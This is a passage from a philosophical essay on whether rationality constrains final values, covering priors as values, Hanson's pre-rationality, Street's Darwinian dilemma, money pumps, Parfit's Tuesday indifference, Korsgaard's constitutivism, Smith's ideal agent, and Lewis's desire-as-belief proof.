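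The essay then applies this to action. Suppose a mind sees a toddler on the train tracks and believes that pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle", an invented word. The mind will not act on this belief unless it is already built to do what it believes is fuzzle. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things makes no difference. One reader objected that the mind would then need a further rule for applying the first, and so on without end. The reply was that the mind does not have to consult this disposition as it would a written rule, because the disposition is how the mind works. Inference and motivation therefore both need machinery that no argument can create in a mind that has none. But another reader pointed out that having to start somewhere does not show that one has started in the right place.

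Yudkowsky takes up that worry in a companion essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. When people are asked why they trust induction, they tend to say that it has worked so far, which is itself an inductive argument. He imagines creatures with the opposite habit, who expect that whatever has happened often will stop happening. When they are asked why they keep using a method that always fails them, they answer that it has never worked before. Both people and these creatures can defend their method by using it. He concludes that we can only examine our minds with the minds we have, and that we should still do this as critically as we can.

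Induction and values are equally hard to defend to someone who shares none of our starting points. They differ more when we judge each by standards the agent already accepts. With the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, an agent using Laplace's rule soon guesses right about 70% of the time, and one using the reversed rule about 30%. Both want to guess right, and both can count their correct guesses. The agent using the reversed rule won't conclude from its wrong guesses that the rule will keep failing, but it is still failing at something it is trying to do. Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger need not be failing at anything he is trying to do.

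Yudkowsky's essay *A Priori* separates why a preference for simple explanations works from how to argue for it. He says it works because the universe is orderly, though he does not know why the universe is orderly. This would not persuade someone who doubts that order, but it means the preference can be right about something outside the mind. For a value such as caring about suffering to be in the same position, some fact would have to make it successful by a standard other than the value itself.

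### Priors as a measure of caring

Wei Dai suggests treating priors as values, which would remove this difference. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers what the weights in a prior over possible worlds could mean. On the usual reading, only one world is real, and each world's weight is how strongly the agent believes it is the real one. The weights might instead measure where the agent thinks it is among many real worlds, or how real each world is. Dai finds all these readings arbitrary, because an agent that has observed nothing has no information for setting the weights. Appealing to evolution doesn't solve the problem, because if our genes gave us a reliable prior, evolution must have worked roughly like Bayesian learning, and then evolution's own "prior" needs explaining.

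Dai leans towards a fourth reading, on which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. Each world w contributes only the product P(w) × U(a, w) to the expected utility of an act a, so P(w) can measure either belief or concern. The weights are still arbitrary, but Dai thinks this may matter less, because an agent is perhaps allowed to have arbitrary values. He also admits that this reading adds another hard problem to those that values already pose.

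Readers of the essay objected that this would make the difference between a creationist and an atheist a matter of taste. They asked why, if nothing makes a prior correct, people shouldn't adopt the most pleasant one and care only about worlds where everything goes well. A defender of the view answered that people don't care that way. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds were real probably wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about simple worlds. The critic replied that when he had tried wishful thinking, he experienced failure. His reply fairly reflects why most people want a prior. They want to predict what will happen to them, and they can't do that with a measure of how much they care about each world.

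The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. If calling an event unlikely means something different from saying its outcomes matter less to us, then probabilities are not a kind of utility, and we are not free to vary them as we might vary our values. Dai could accept that people use the words differently and still doubt that anything makes one prior correct. Dai's proposal preserves the comparison between priors and values, but it also makes induction itself a preference.

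### Priors that depend on an accident of birth

Even if every agent must start somewhere, learning where its starting point came from might give it a reason to revise it. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives the example of someone firmly convinced that fleas sing, who learns that experimenters adjusted their brain to produce odd beliefs. Keeping the conviction would seem irrational. He argues that something similar holds when two people's priors differ because of a genetic lottery.

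Standard Bayesian models cannot express this thought, because in them every agent knows everyone's prior for certain. Hanson therefore adds a "pre-prior", q, which contains the agent's credences about how people came to have their priors. He then requires the agent's prior to be the one it would reach by conditionalising its pre-prior on the fact that nature had handed out these particular priors:

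q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E),

where pᵢ is the agent's own prior and E is any event. He calls this condition pre-rationality.

Suppose Ann and her brother each had an even chance of inheriting a gene for optimism or one for pessimism. The optimism gene produces a prior credence of 0.8 that next year's harvest will be good, and the pessimism gene produces 0.4. Ann's pre-prior credence in a good harvest is 0.6, and she gets the optimism gene. Which gene she got had nothing to do with the harvest, so learning the result should leave her at 0.6. Her actual prior of 0.8 therefore breaks the condition. If her brother starts from the same pre-prior, he should be at 0.6 too. To keep 0.8, Ann would have to believe that people tend to get the optimism gene when the harvest is going to be good, and nothing in genetics supports that.

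The same goes for two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute the disagreement to their priors, each must think that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe really was more likely. Each must also think that the other's prior had no such link to the truth, except through its connection to his own. People who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same prior.

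The weak point in Hanson's argument is the pre-rationality condition, which has to hold for every prior the agent might have had. Most of us think that if we had been born with a credence of 0.9 in winning the lottery, our tickets would still have been worthless. This belief violates pre-rationality, but it is not obviously unreasonable. Hanson also lets pre-priors differ, so a person with an unusual pre-prior can still disagree with others. He allows that a prior may depend on attitudes that are average for the species, so his argument does not threaten whatever trust in induction humans share.

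The argument applies to final values only if there are facts for them to track. Suppose a gene makes Ann care more about strangers than her brother does. If her concern is just part of her utility function, it is not a claim about the world, so there is no fact that the gene failed to track. She may feel uneasy that so much depended on chance, but she has not made a mistake. If instead her concern is a belief that strangers matter regardless of what anyone thinks, she can ask whether the gene would have given her that belief even if it were false. An accidental origin is therefore a bigger problem for people who think there are facts about value than for people who think there are none.

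### Street's evolutionary argument

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks this question about the values that nearly all human beings share. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are valuable independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Across cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have thought the opposite, but creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Natural selection probably influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies that chimpanzees also have and from which our considered judgements grew. Street suggests that if we had evolved as lions did, males might feel called upon to kill other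 males' offspring. She stresses that the biology is partly speculative and that her argument depends on its broad outline being correct.

Realists must then say how natural selection relates to the facts about value. If there is no relation, our values could match those facts only by luck, as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Reflection cannot fix this, because people who reflect on their values test some of them against others, and evolution has shaped them all.

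If there is a relation between evolution's influence on our values and the facts about value, the obvious one is that our ancestors did better because they could detect what was really valuable. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. A creature that cares for its offspring leaves more of them whether or not offspring are valuable, so facts about value add nothing to the explanation. They also don't help explain the tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many people now reject.

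She thinks beliefs about fires and predators avoid the problem, because we can't explain why believing in a fire was useful without mentioning the fire. In terms of the odds formula, someone is far more likely to believe there is a fire when there is one than when there isn't. On her account of evolution, people would be equally likely to believe that their children matter whether or not their children do, so their belief is no evidence that it is true.

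Some realists answer that evolution could have led us to the truth without our ancestors detecting it. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls this a pre-established harmony, and Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, argues for one based on pleasure and pain. Evolution made us enjoy food, company and our children's welfare, and we came to value what we enjoy. If pleasure is usually good for the person who has it, then evolution made these things good for us by making them pleasant, and so gave us true beliefs about them. If pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad, then many of our evaluative beliefs are false, and realists can admit it. Skarsaune concedes that other inherited tendencies, such as returning ill for ill and favouring one's own group, may have misled us, but thinks they are weaker, since Christian ethics rejects the first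 and many people reject the second.

Street anticipated an appeal to pain. She argues that the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude, because a sensation that nobody was inclined to avoid would hardly be bad in itself. Skarsaune replies that realists need facts about value to be independent only of what people judge to be valuable, not of what they like or dislike. This seems right about many realists, but the reply still assumes that pleasure is usually good, which is one of the beliefs whose origin is in question.

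In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova doubts that anyone can fairly forbid such assumptions. If we could trust a set of beliefs only after showing, without using any of them, that they are likely to be true, we would have to give up perception too, and evolutionary theory with it. If Street claims only that evolution gives us positive evidence of error, she must show that adaptive values differ from true ones, which requires some view about which values are true. For example, we think evolution misled us about outsiders because we already think it is wrong to mistreat them. The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common objection, that the argument would equally undermine realism about reasons for belief. Street leaves that topic aside in her paper, though she suspects that the argument extends to it.

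These replies weaken the claim that evolution has shown our values to be mistaken, but they do less to restore the comparison with factual beliefs. Using our senses to check our senses sometimes reveals errors, such as optical illusions. A check on values that takes basic values for granted is easier to pass. Darwin speculated that if people had evolved like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Such creatures could pass the check by assuming that killing brothers is good and concluding that evolution had luckily led them to see it.

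Street avoids the dilemma by giving up realism. On the view she sketches, evolution and other causes give each of us a starting set of evaluative attitudes, and what we have reason to do depends on which of our judgements would survive scrutiny in light of the others. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment can still be wrong, if that judgement would not survive. The origin of the whole set does not count against it, because there is no independent evaluative truth that it could fail to match. But two people who started from different attitudes could then reach opposite conclusions about what they have reason to do, and both could be right.

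## Arguments that reason itself constrains what to value

Unlike Street, rationalists think reason can require people to change their starting attitudes, because it forbids some final values or requires others, even if no fact entails this. Some of their arguments support only a requirement of consistency, which many Humeans also accept. Others are meant to show that every agent must care about other people. A useful test for each argument is whether it would bind a purely probabilistic agent, one that accepts only the laws of probability, conditionalisation and expected utility theory.

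### Paying to keep what one has

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of a money pump set in 1955. A dean offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets a better title for slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the title. She pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, C to B and B to A, and ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

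An academic can avoid this loss if she knows in advance that the dean will offer the same three swaps and charge only for the last. She can work backwards. If she held B, she would pay to get A back. So once she holds C, she is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A less $20, and she would keep C. She therefore accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, block this escape by having the agent pay first. In one version, the dean first offers to let her keep A for $20, with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C. She knows that she would accept C at the last stage, so at the second stage she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first stage she is therefore choosing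 between A less $20 and B. She still prefers A, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she can predict that she would not.

She might object that paying needlessly for A is a different outcome from simply having A and $20 less, and that she would rather have B than be cheated. Gustafsson replies that if agents could distinguish outcomes as finely as they liked, no sequence of choices would ever count as inconsistent. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever reason requires an agent to be indifferent between them. That is a large assumption for an argument about only the form of preferences. Someone who agrees with Hume that reason never requires indifference could redescribe the outcomes and avoid every money pump.

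Another objection is that losing money is a fault only by the standards of someone who wants money. Gustafsson agrees that it is not irrational to freely give up money one does not want. But the dean could ask for anything else the academic would rather keep, such as an afternoon of her time, so she loses by her own standards. Those standards conflict, however. She prefers A to A less $20, yet she also prefers A less $20 to B, B to C, and C to A. She saw each swap as an improvement, so a sceptic can ask why she should trust the first preference, which makes the outcome a loss, over the other three. The pump shows that she cannot satisfy all her preferences together. That gives her a reason to revise them only if she minds, as most people would after losing money this way.

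Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend four requirements on preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that offers X to one that offers Y with the same probability and is otherwise identical.
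- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

He finds money pumps for the first three requirements and something close to one for continuity. Together, the four requirements entail that the agent acts as expected utility theory recommends, at least when each prospect has finitely many possible outcomes. A probabilistic agent therefore cannot have the academic's preferences, since no numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). An agent that accepted only the rules for credences could have those preferences. But philosophers defend the laws of probability with similar arguments about bets, and it would be odd to accept those arguments and reject the one about the dean.

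These requirements leave the content of values almost entirely open. If a utility function u meets all four, so does −u, which reverses every preference. If the thirsty agent's utilities were reversed, to −10 for clean water and 50 for contaminated water, it would be just as consistent. It would not drink at first, because drinking has an expected utility of −7, but it would drink after a positive test for contamination raised the expected utility to 14. Consistency alone therefore cannot rule out a whole set of final values without also ruling out its exact opposite.

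### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks that reason demands more than consistency. He says that Hume considered only reasons for believing and overlooked reasons for acting. On Parfit's view, a desire can be irrational even if it doesn't rest on a false belief, if it gives the person no reason to act. He uses "irrational" broadly, for anything open to rational criticism, but he is lenient about tastes. He thinks nobody is irrational for loving or hating cold showers, and he calls wanting parsley on the moon "an excellent whim".

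Parfit describes a man who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows how much it will hurt, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. People sometimes have a reason to choose the worse of two pains, such as penance or toughening themselves, but this man has no such reason. Parfit concludes that the man's pattern of concern is irrational.

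This verdict rests on the premise that it is irrational to care less about an equally bad pain merely because it falls on the far side of an arbitrary line in time or space. Parfit applies the premise to a man who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit also applies it to a man who cares greatly about strangers who live within a mile of his home and very little about those just beyond it. But he says that someone who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational. So even if Parfit is right, his view rules out some uneven kinds of concern for others but allows having none.

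A probabilistic agent could reject the premise. Expected utility theory allows any weights on each day's pain, so we can represent indifference to Tuesdays with a weight of 0 for Tuesdays and 1 for other days. The man in Parfit's example does have a problem, because his attitude changes overnight. On Monday he would pay to move a mild operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even if it would hurt far more, and just after midnight he would pay to move it back, so he pays twice and ends up with the original operation. But anyone whose preferences change predictably can have this problem, and Parfit's man would avoid it if he stayed indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesday itself.

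Street defends a man of this more stable kind, whom she calls Indy. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that he no longer seems clearly irrational when we imagine him in detail. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals, so he does not really suffer. The essay replies that Indy is then avoiding suffering like everyone else, and has noticed that pain on Tuesdays causes him none. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him.

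The essay tests whether he cares about the day itself by giving him a choice. A machine can either give him the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday, or give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. Choosing Tuesday no longer looks sane, because he would not be detached from the suffering.

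This seems to me to defeat Indy's defence, but it does not prove that true indifference to Tuesdays is irrational.

The essay rests that verdict on intuition. A Bayesian who finds some coherent priors unreasonable cannot easily dismiss such intuitions. Someone who expects bread to nourish him every day except next Tuesday breaks no law of probability, yet few people would call his expectation reasonable. But he will turn out to be wrong about the bread, whereas nothing that happens will disappoint a man who never minds suffering on Tuesdays, even while he is suffering.

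### What acting might commit one to

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, tries to show that anyone who makes choices must accept a particular final value. According to Walden, she holds that using practical reason commits us to Kant's categorical imperative, from which specific duties follow, while Street denies that it commits us to much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls Kantian views of this kind the most ambitious form of constructivism because, on these views, moral obligations bind all rational beings, whatever they desire.

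Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need a reason, and Korsgaard thinks reasons come from how people value themselves, for example as a parent, a teacher or a citizen. A person can give up any one of these identities, but not all of them, because then she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs some such identity because she is a reflective creature, and being such a creature is what Korsgaard means by "humanity". So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity, as the source of all her reasons. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are shareable by nature, much as the meanings of words are, so a person who values her own humanity must value everyone else's too.

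These arguments depend mostly on the claim that if an agent needs something in order to value anything, it must value that thing for its own sake. A woman who loves looking at the sea has a reason to protect her eyes, but she need not value them apart from what they let her see. Similarly, an agent whose utility function counted only hydrogen atoms would want to preserve its ability to reason, as a means to more hydrogen. It could coherently do this without valuing reflective creatures for their own sake. The step from oneself to other people is also open to doubt. I can understand why your headache gives you a reason to take an aspirin without having any reason to fetch you one.

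David Enoch grants for the sake of argument that being an agent commits one to valuing humanity. He then imagines a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever is essential to agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. When told that it cannot count as an agent unless it values humanity, the shmagent replies that it doesn't mind. Someone who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but that gives him no reason to start. Enoch thinks the commitment gives us a reason to value humanity only if we already have a reason to be agents, and that the nature of agency cannot supply that reason.

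Some of Korsgaard's allies answer that, unlike chess, agency is inescapable. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is what agents do. But being unable to leave a game is not obviously a reason to care about winning it. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues more convincingly that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. A parent can have reasons to feed a child without ever having had a good reason to become a parent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. These replies may show that agency could be a source of reasons, but not that one of those reasons is to value humanity, as Korsgaard claims. The agent that counts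 hydrogen atoms can reject that claim without wishing to be a shmagent.

### Caligula and the ideal agent

In his original argument for convergence, which he has since given up, Smith assumed that people would come to agree about what is desirable as their arguments improved, and that their desires would change with their beliefs. He attributed lasting disagreement to groupthink or intellectual arrogance. Because he claimed that every possible agent would converge, one exception would refute the claim.

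The usual example is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants, and has perfectly consistent desires. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people. She can still condemn him by her own values and want others to stop him, but she denies that he must be making a mistake. Reflective equilibrium need not correct him either. As Smith (2025) observes in *The Ethics of Agency*, someone can start from judgements that most of us consider completely unacceptable and keep them to the end.

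Smith now argues from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A good parasite, for example, lives off its host successfully. Agents form beliefs about how to get what they want and act on those beliefs, so Smith ranks agents by how well they do this. An ideal agent does what she has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were different. He thinks even a Humean should include self-control in this ideal, because an agent is more reliable if she can correct herself, perhaps with a sharp pinch, when her strongest desire departs from what she has most reason to do.

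Even if an agent has self-control, her present desires may lead her to undermine what she will want later, and other agents may get in her way. Smith says that a Humean can only stipulate that this does not happen, for instance because everyone's desires happen to harmonise, or because the ideal agent is strong enough to dominate the rest. He proposes instead that ideal agents share two final desires. One is that all agents have the abilities and knowledge they need to satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities and that knowledge, unless that person's aims require interfering with others. Anyone who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism, and self-control allows her to respond to it. Ideal agents could still differ in their other desires, so they would converge less than Smith once argued. *The Ethics of Agency* derives from agency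 two moral principles that have to be weighed against each other, one resembling a duty-based rule and the other a concern for good consequences.

Smith's crucial premise is that an agent is defective if it lacks desires that would make agents in general more reliable. But Caligula's plans are protected by other people's willingness not to interfere with him, and sharing that willingness does not directly help him. Smith answers that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, but Caligula could agree that such a world would be safer and still want to be the one exception in it. Lindeman reports in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* that Michael Bukowski has argued at length that Smith cannot defend several of the premises he needs to show that these desires belong to ideal agency. Lindeman offers a limited defence of Smith's view.

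An agent that weighs outcomes by their probability would value cooperation only as far as it served the values it already had. Suppose Caligula wants to cause as much suffering as possible. With everyone against him, he has a 0.5 chance of causing 100 units of suffering. If he joined a pact of non-interference, he could use loopholes to cause 20 units for certain. He should stay out, because his expected total outside the pact is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If his chance of success fell to 0.1, the expected total would be 10 and he should join, but he would be keeping the peace as a means to suffering.

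Even if Smith is right and Caligula knows it, so that his credence that he ought to help people is 1, his utility function could stay the same. To stop torturing people, he would need a desire to do what he ought, or some rational requirement that his desires follow his beliefs about what is desirable. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a related difficulty for Timothy Williamson's realism about value. It grants that this kind of realism is easy to establish, but objects that realists have wanted something more, which it describes with Gibbard's phrase "conclusive to-be-doneness".

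## Lewis's proof against treating desire as a belief about the good

Many rationalists think that reason requires an agent's desires to follow its beliefs about what is good. The philosopher David Lewis, who sided with Hume, argued in 1988 and again in 1996 that an agent cannot satisfy a simple version of this requirement if it also conditionalises, meaning that it revises its beliefs as probability theory recommends.

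### The thesis

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) imagines that your philosophy department is choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume would say that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that you had two desires, a "warm" one for Neiss's company and a "cold" one to hire the best philosopher, and that cold desires move people too.

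The example fits both accounts, so Lewis turned to decision theory, where he could write the opponent's claim as an equation. Let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good, and let V(A) be the desirability of A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for any rational agent and any proposition A,

V(A) = P(Å).

If you are 80% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you should want Meane to get it to degree 0.8. (In Jeffrey's theory several pairs of credences and desirabilities can represent the same agent equally well, so the equality can hold on only some of them.)

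Lewis tests the thesis within Jeffrey's decision theory, where V(A) must also equal the average desirability of the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each is given A.

The proof also assumes Invariance, the premise that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. This seems reasonable in the case of the thirsty agent. Before the water test, drinking had a desirability of 7. That figure was calculated from credences conditional on drinking, so it stays at 7 if the agent learns only that it is going to drink.

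### The proof

Write P′ and V′ for the agent's credences and desirabilities after it learns A. The 1996 proof then runs as follows:

1. V(A) = P(Å), by the thesis.
2. V′(A) = P′(Å), by the thesis again, because the agent is still rational after learning A.
3. P′(Å) = P(Å | A), by conditionalisation.
4. V′(A) = V(A), by Invariance.
5. Therefore P(Å) = P(Å | A).

The last line means that A and Å are independent, so learning that A is true does not change the agent's confidence that A is good. An agent might have credences like this, but new evidence can change them. Suppose A is "the town will build the bridge", and the agent starts with equal credence in each of the four combinations of A and Å being true or false. Then an adviser whom it trusts completely says that if the town does not build the bridge, it will have passed up something good. This is equivalent to "A or Å", so it rules out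 the possibility that both are false.

| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds the bridge, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town builds the bridge, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town does not build it, but that would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town does not build it, and that would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence in Å | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence in Å given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

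Before the advice, the agent's credence that the bridge is good was 1/2, whether or not it assumed that the town would build the bridge. The advice raises this credence to 2/3 without that assumption but leaves it at 1/2 with it. By the thesis, the agent should now want the bridge to degree 2/3. If the agent then learned that the town was going to build the bridge, it should want the bridge to degree 1/2, but Invariance forbids that change.

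This result does not depend much on the numbers. Learning "A or Å" always raises the credence in Å, unless the agent was already certain of one or the other, and never changes the credence in Å given A. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use different evidence, that A and Å are not both true. With the same four possibilities, this leaves a credence of 1/3 in Å and 0 in Å given A. Other evidence makes the credence in Å lower than the credence in Å given A. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, conclude that claiming only that desires are nearly equal or proportional to beliefs about the good would not help, because the gaps between the two credences can be large and go either way.

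### When a thing is evidence for its own goodness

Independence is implausible even before anyone learns anything, because the fact that something happens is often evidence that it is good. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller (2000) retells an example by the philosopher Huw Price. A nephew who cares only about money is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha. He will inherit a fortune if she dies while the economy is doing well, and nothing if she dies in a recession. Agatha would hate to die when the markets are down, so she will try to stay alive through any recession.

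Suppose that the chance of a recession next year is 1/2, and that Agatha has a 1/4 chance of dying next year if there is one and a 1/2 chance if there is not. For the nephew, her death would be good just in case there is no recession, so his credence that it would be good is 1/2. But her death would be evidence against a recession. Given that she dies, the probability that there is no recession is

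(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3.

If he assigns a desirability of 1 to her dying and leaving a fortune, and 0 to her dying and leaving nothing, Jeffrey's formula gives her death a desirability of 2/3. The thesis gives 1/2, so the two conflict without any change in his credences.

Price proposed replacing the thesis with V(A) = P(Å | A), which gives 2/3 in this case. Piller objects that, on this proposal, people who are sure that whatever happens will be good would have to value A and its opposite equally highly. That is strange, but such people would seem to have nothing left to wish for.

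Lewis's own reply to Price limits what his proof can show. As Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reconstructs it, Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to

V(A) = P(G | A),

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. G is the same for every agent, so two rational agents with the same priors and the same evidence would have to want the same things. Lewis called this view Desire by Necessity. He thought it was the wrong form of opposition to Hume, but he did not try to refute it. His proof therefore leaves alone one of the most ambitious claims a rationalist could make, that reason directs every agent towards a single objective good.

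### Expected goodness instead of belief

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that Hume's opponents never needed the simple thesis. They should say that a rational agent wants a thing as much as the goodness it expects from it:

V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A).

If worlds come in only two grades, 1 and 0, this reduces to P(the world is good | A). With more grades, it also avoids a problem that Bradley and Stefánsson raise for the simple thesis in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016). Two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and will drown without help. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so on the simple thesis your desire to save her is close to 1. You find it about twice as desirable to save both, so your desire to save both would have to be close to 2, but no credence can exceed 1.

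To keep the simple thesis, you would have to be less than about 50% sure that saving Ann is good. With six friends in the water and each life counting equally, you could be at most one-sixth sure that saving any one of them is good. The thesis itself sets the zero of desirability at what is certainly bad, which answers the objection that "twice as desirable" is meaningless because desirability has no natural zero. Saving both is then twice as desirable as saving Ann if you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a gamble with an even chance of saving both or neither. Many people might have that attitude, and it doesn't look irrational.

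Broome's formula can handle this case. A world where both friends drown might be good to degree 0, one where only one survives to degree 0.5, and one where both survive to degree 1. You can then be certain that saving Ann alone is good to some degree and still desire saving both twice as strongly.

Lewis's proof does not apply to the formula because an expectation is calculated from conditional credences, which can behave differently from the credence in any single proposition. When the agent learned "A or Å", its credence in Å rose, but all its credences conditional on A stayed the same. In work on sentences of the form "if A, then B", Lewis had shown in the 1970s that, except in trivial cases, no fixed proposition has a credence that always equals a given conditional credence. Broome therefore warns against equating the credence that A is good to some degree with the credence that the world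 is good to that degree given A.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's. If we group the worlds in A by how good they are, every world in the group for g has desirability g, so Jeffrey's average over the groups is Broome's expectation. But this derivation assumes that the agent values each complete world exactly as much as it is good. If goodness is independent of desire, that assumption is exactly what the dispute with Hume is about. Caligula could accept that a world full of suffering is bad and still give it the highest desirability without breaking any of Jeffrey's rules.

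Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. He considers the three conditions reasonable, but a defender of the thesis would have to give up one of them.

### Letting the meaning of "good" change

Lewis's proof treats Å as the same proposition while the agent's credences change. Hájek and Pettit accept the proof, but note that in some theories of ethics "good" works like "here" or "I", so what it expresses depends on the speaker and the speaker's state of mind. On one such view, which G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "the bridge is good" means that the speaker approves of it. When the adviser's remark changes the agent's attitudes, the sentence may then express a different proposition. The 2/3 was the agent's credence in the old proposition, and the credence in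 the new one may match the agent's desire.

Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it was "too easy". For almost any degree of desire, there is some proposition that the agent believes to exactly that degree. If we may choose a new one each time, the equation will hold, but we have no reason to say that the chosen proposition is about goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that we can use a theory of ethics to choose the proposition. Their best case uses "right" instead of "good". Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that the right act for a person is the one with the highest expected goodness, given that person's own credences. What is right for a person can then change as they learn more, even if goodness is objective and the same for everyone. People who believe in objective value can therefore use this reply, but it links desire only to beliefs about which act is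 right.

The reply has a more serious drawback when applied to "good" itself. If I call the bridge good and you deny it, each of us is reporting an attitude, so we don't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. That may explain why they keep talking, but the suggestion works only where their minds do work alike, and Caligula's victims had little reason to assume that his mind worked like theirs.

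Campbell reaches a similar place while trying to defend the original thesis. He introduces the proposition H, that a good state of affairs obtains, and reasons that it would trivially be good if H were true. By the thesis, V(H) is then 1 and V(not H) is 0, and with Jeffrey's formula and Invariance he derives

P(Å) = P(H | A).

On Campbell's view, the credence in "A is good" is really a conditional credence. A and Å would then always be independent, and Lewis would have begged the question by treating them as separate propositions that the agent could combine in four ways. An obvious objection comes from Lewis's older result that the credence in a fixed proposition cannot keep matching a conditional credence as the agent's beliefs change. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave against desire as belief, and that philosophers still dispute it. But the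 adviser's remark about the bridge raises the same problem for any Å that is an ordinary proposition. Campbell's derivation gives the defender of desire as belief a reason to deny that "A is good" expresses an ordinary proposition, but this is a large concession for someone who wanted desires to follow ordinary beliefs.

### The escape through causal decision theory

Jeffrey's theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act, while causal decision theory weights it by how likely the act is to cause it. The difference matters in Newcomb's problem, where a very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the closed box is empty, but does not cause it to be empty.

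Byrne and Hájek (1997) argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that Hume's opponents can escape the proof by measuring desire in this causal way, because Invariance then fails. Suppose you think the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. Taking both boxes then has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000. If you then learn that you will take both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time in such cases, the closed box is almost certainly empty and the expected value falls to 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Learning A has changed the value of A, so the fourth line of the proof is false.

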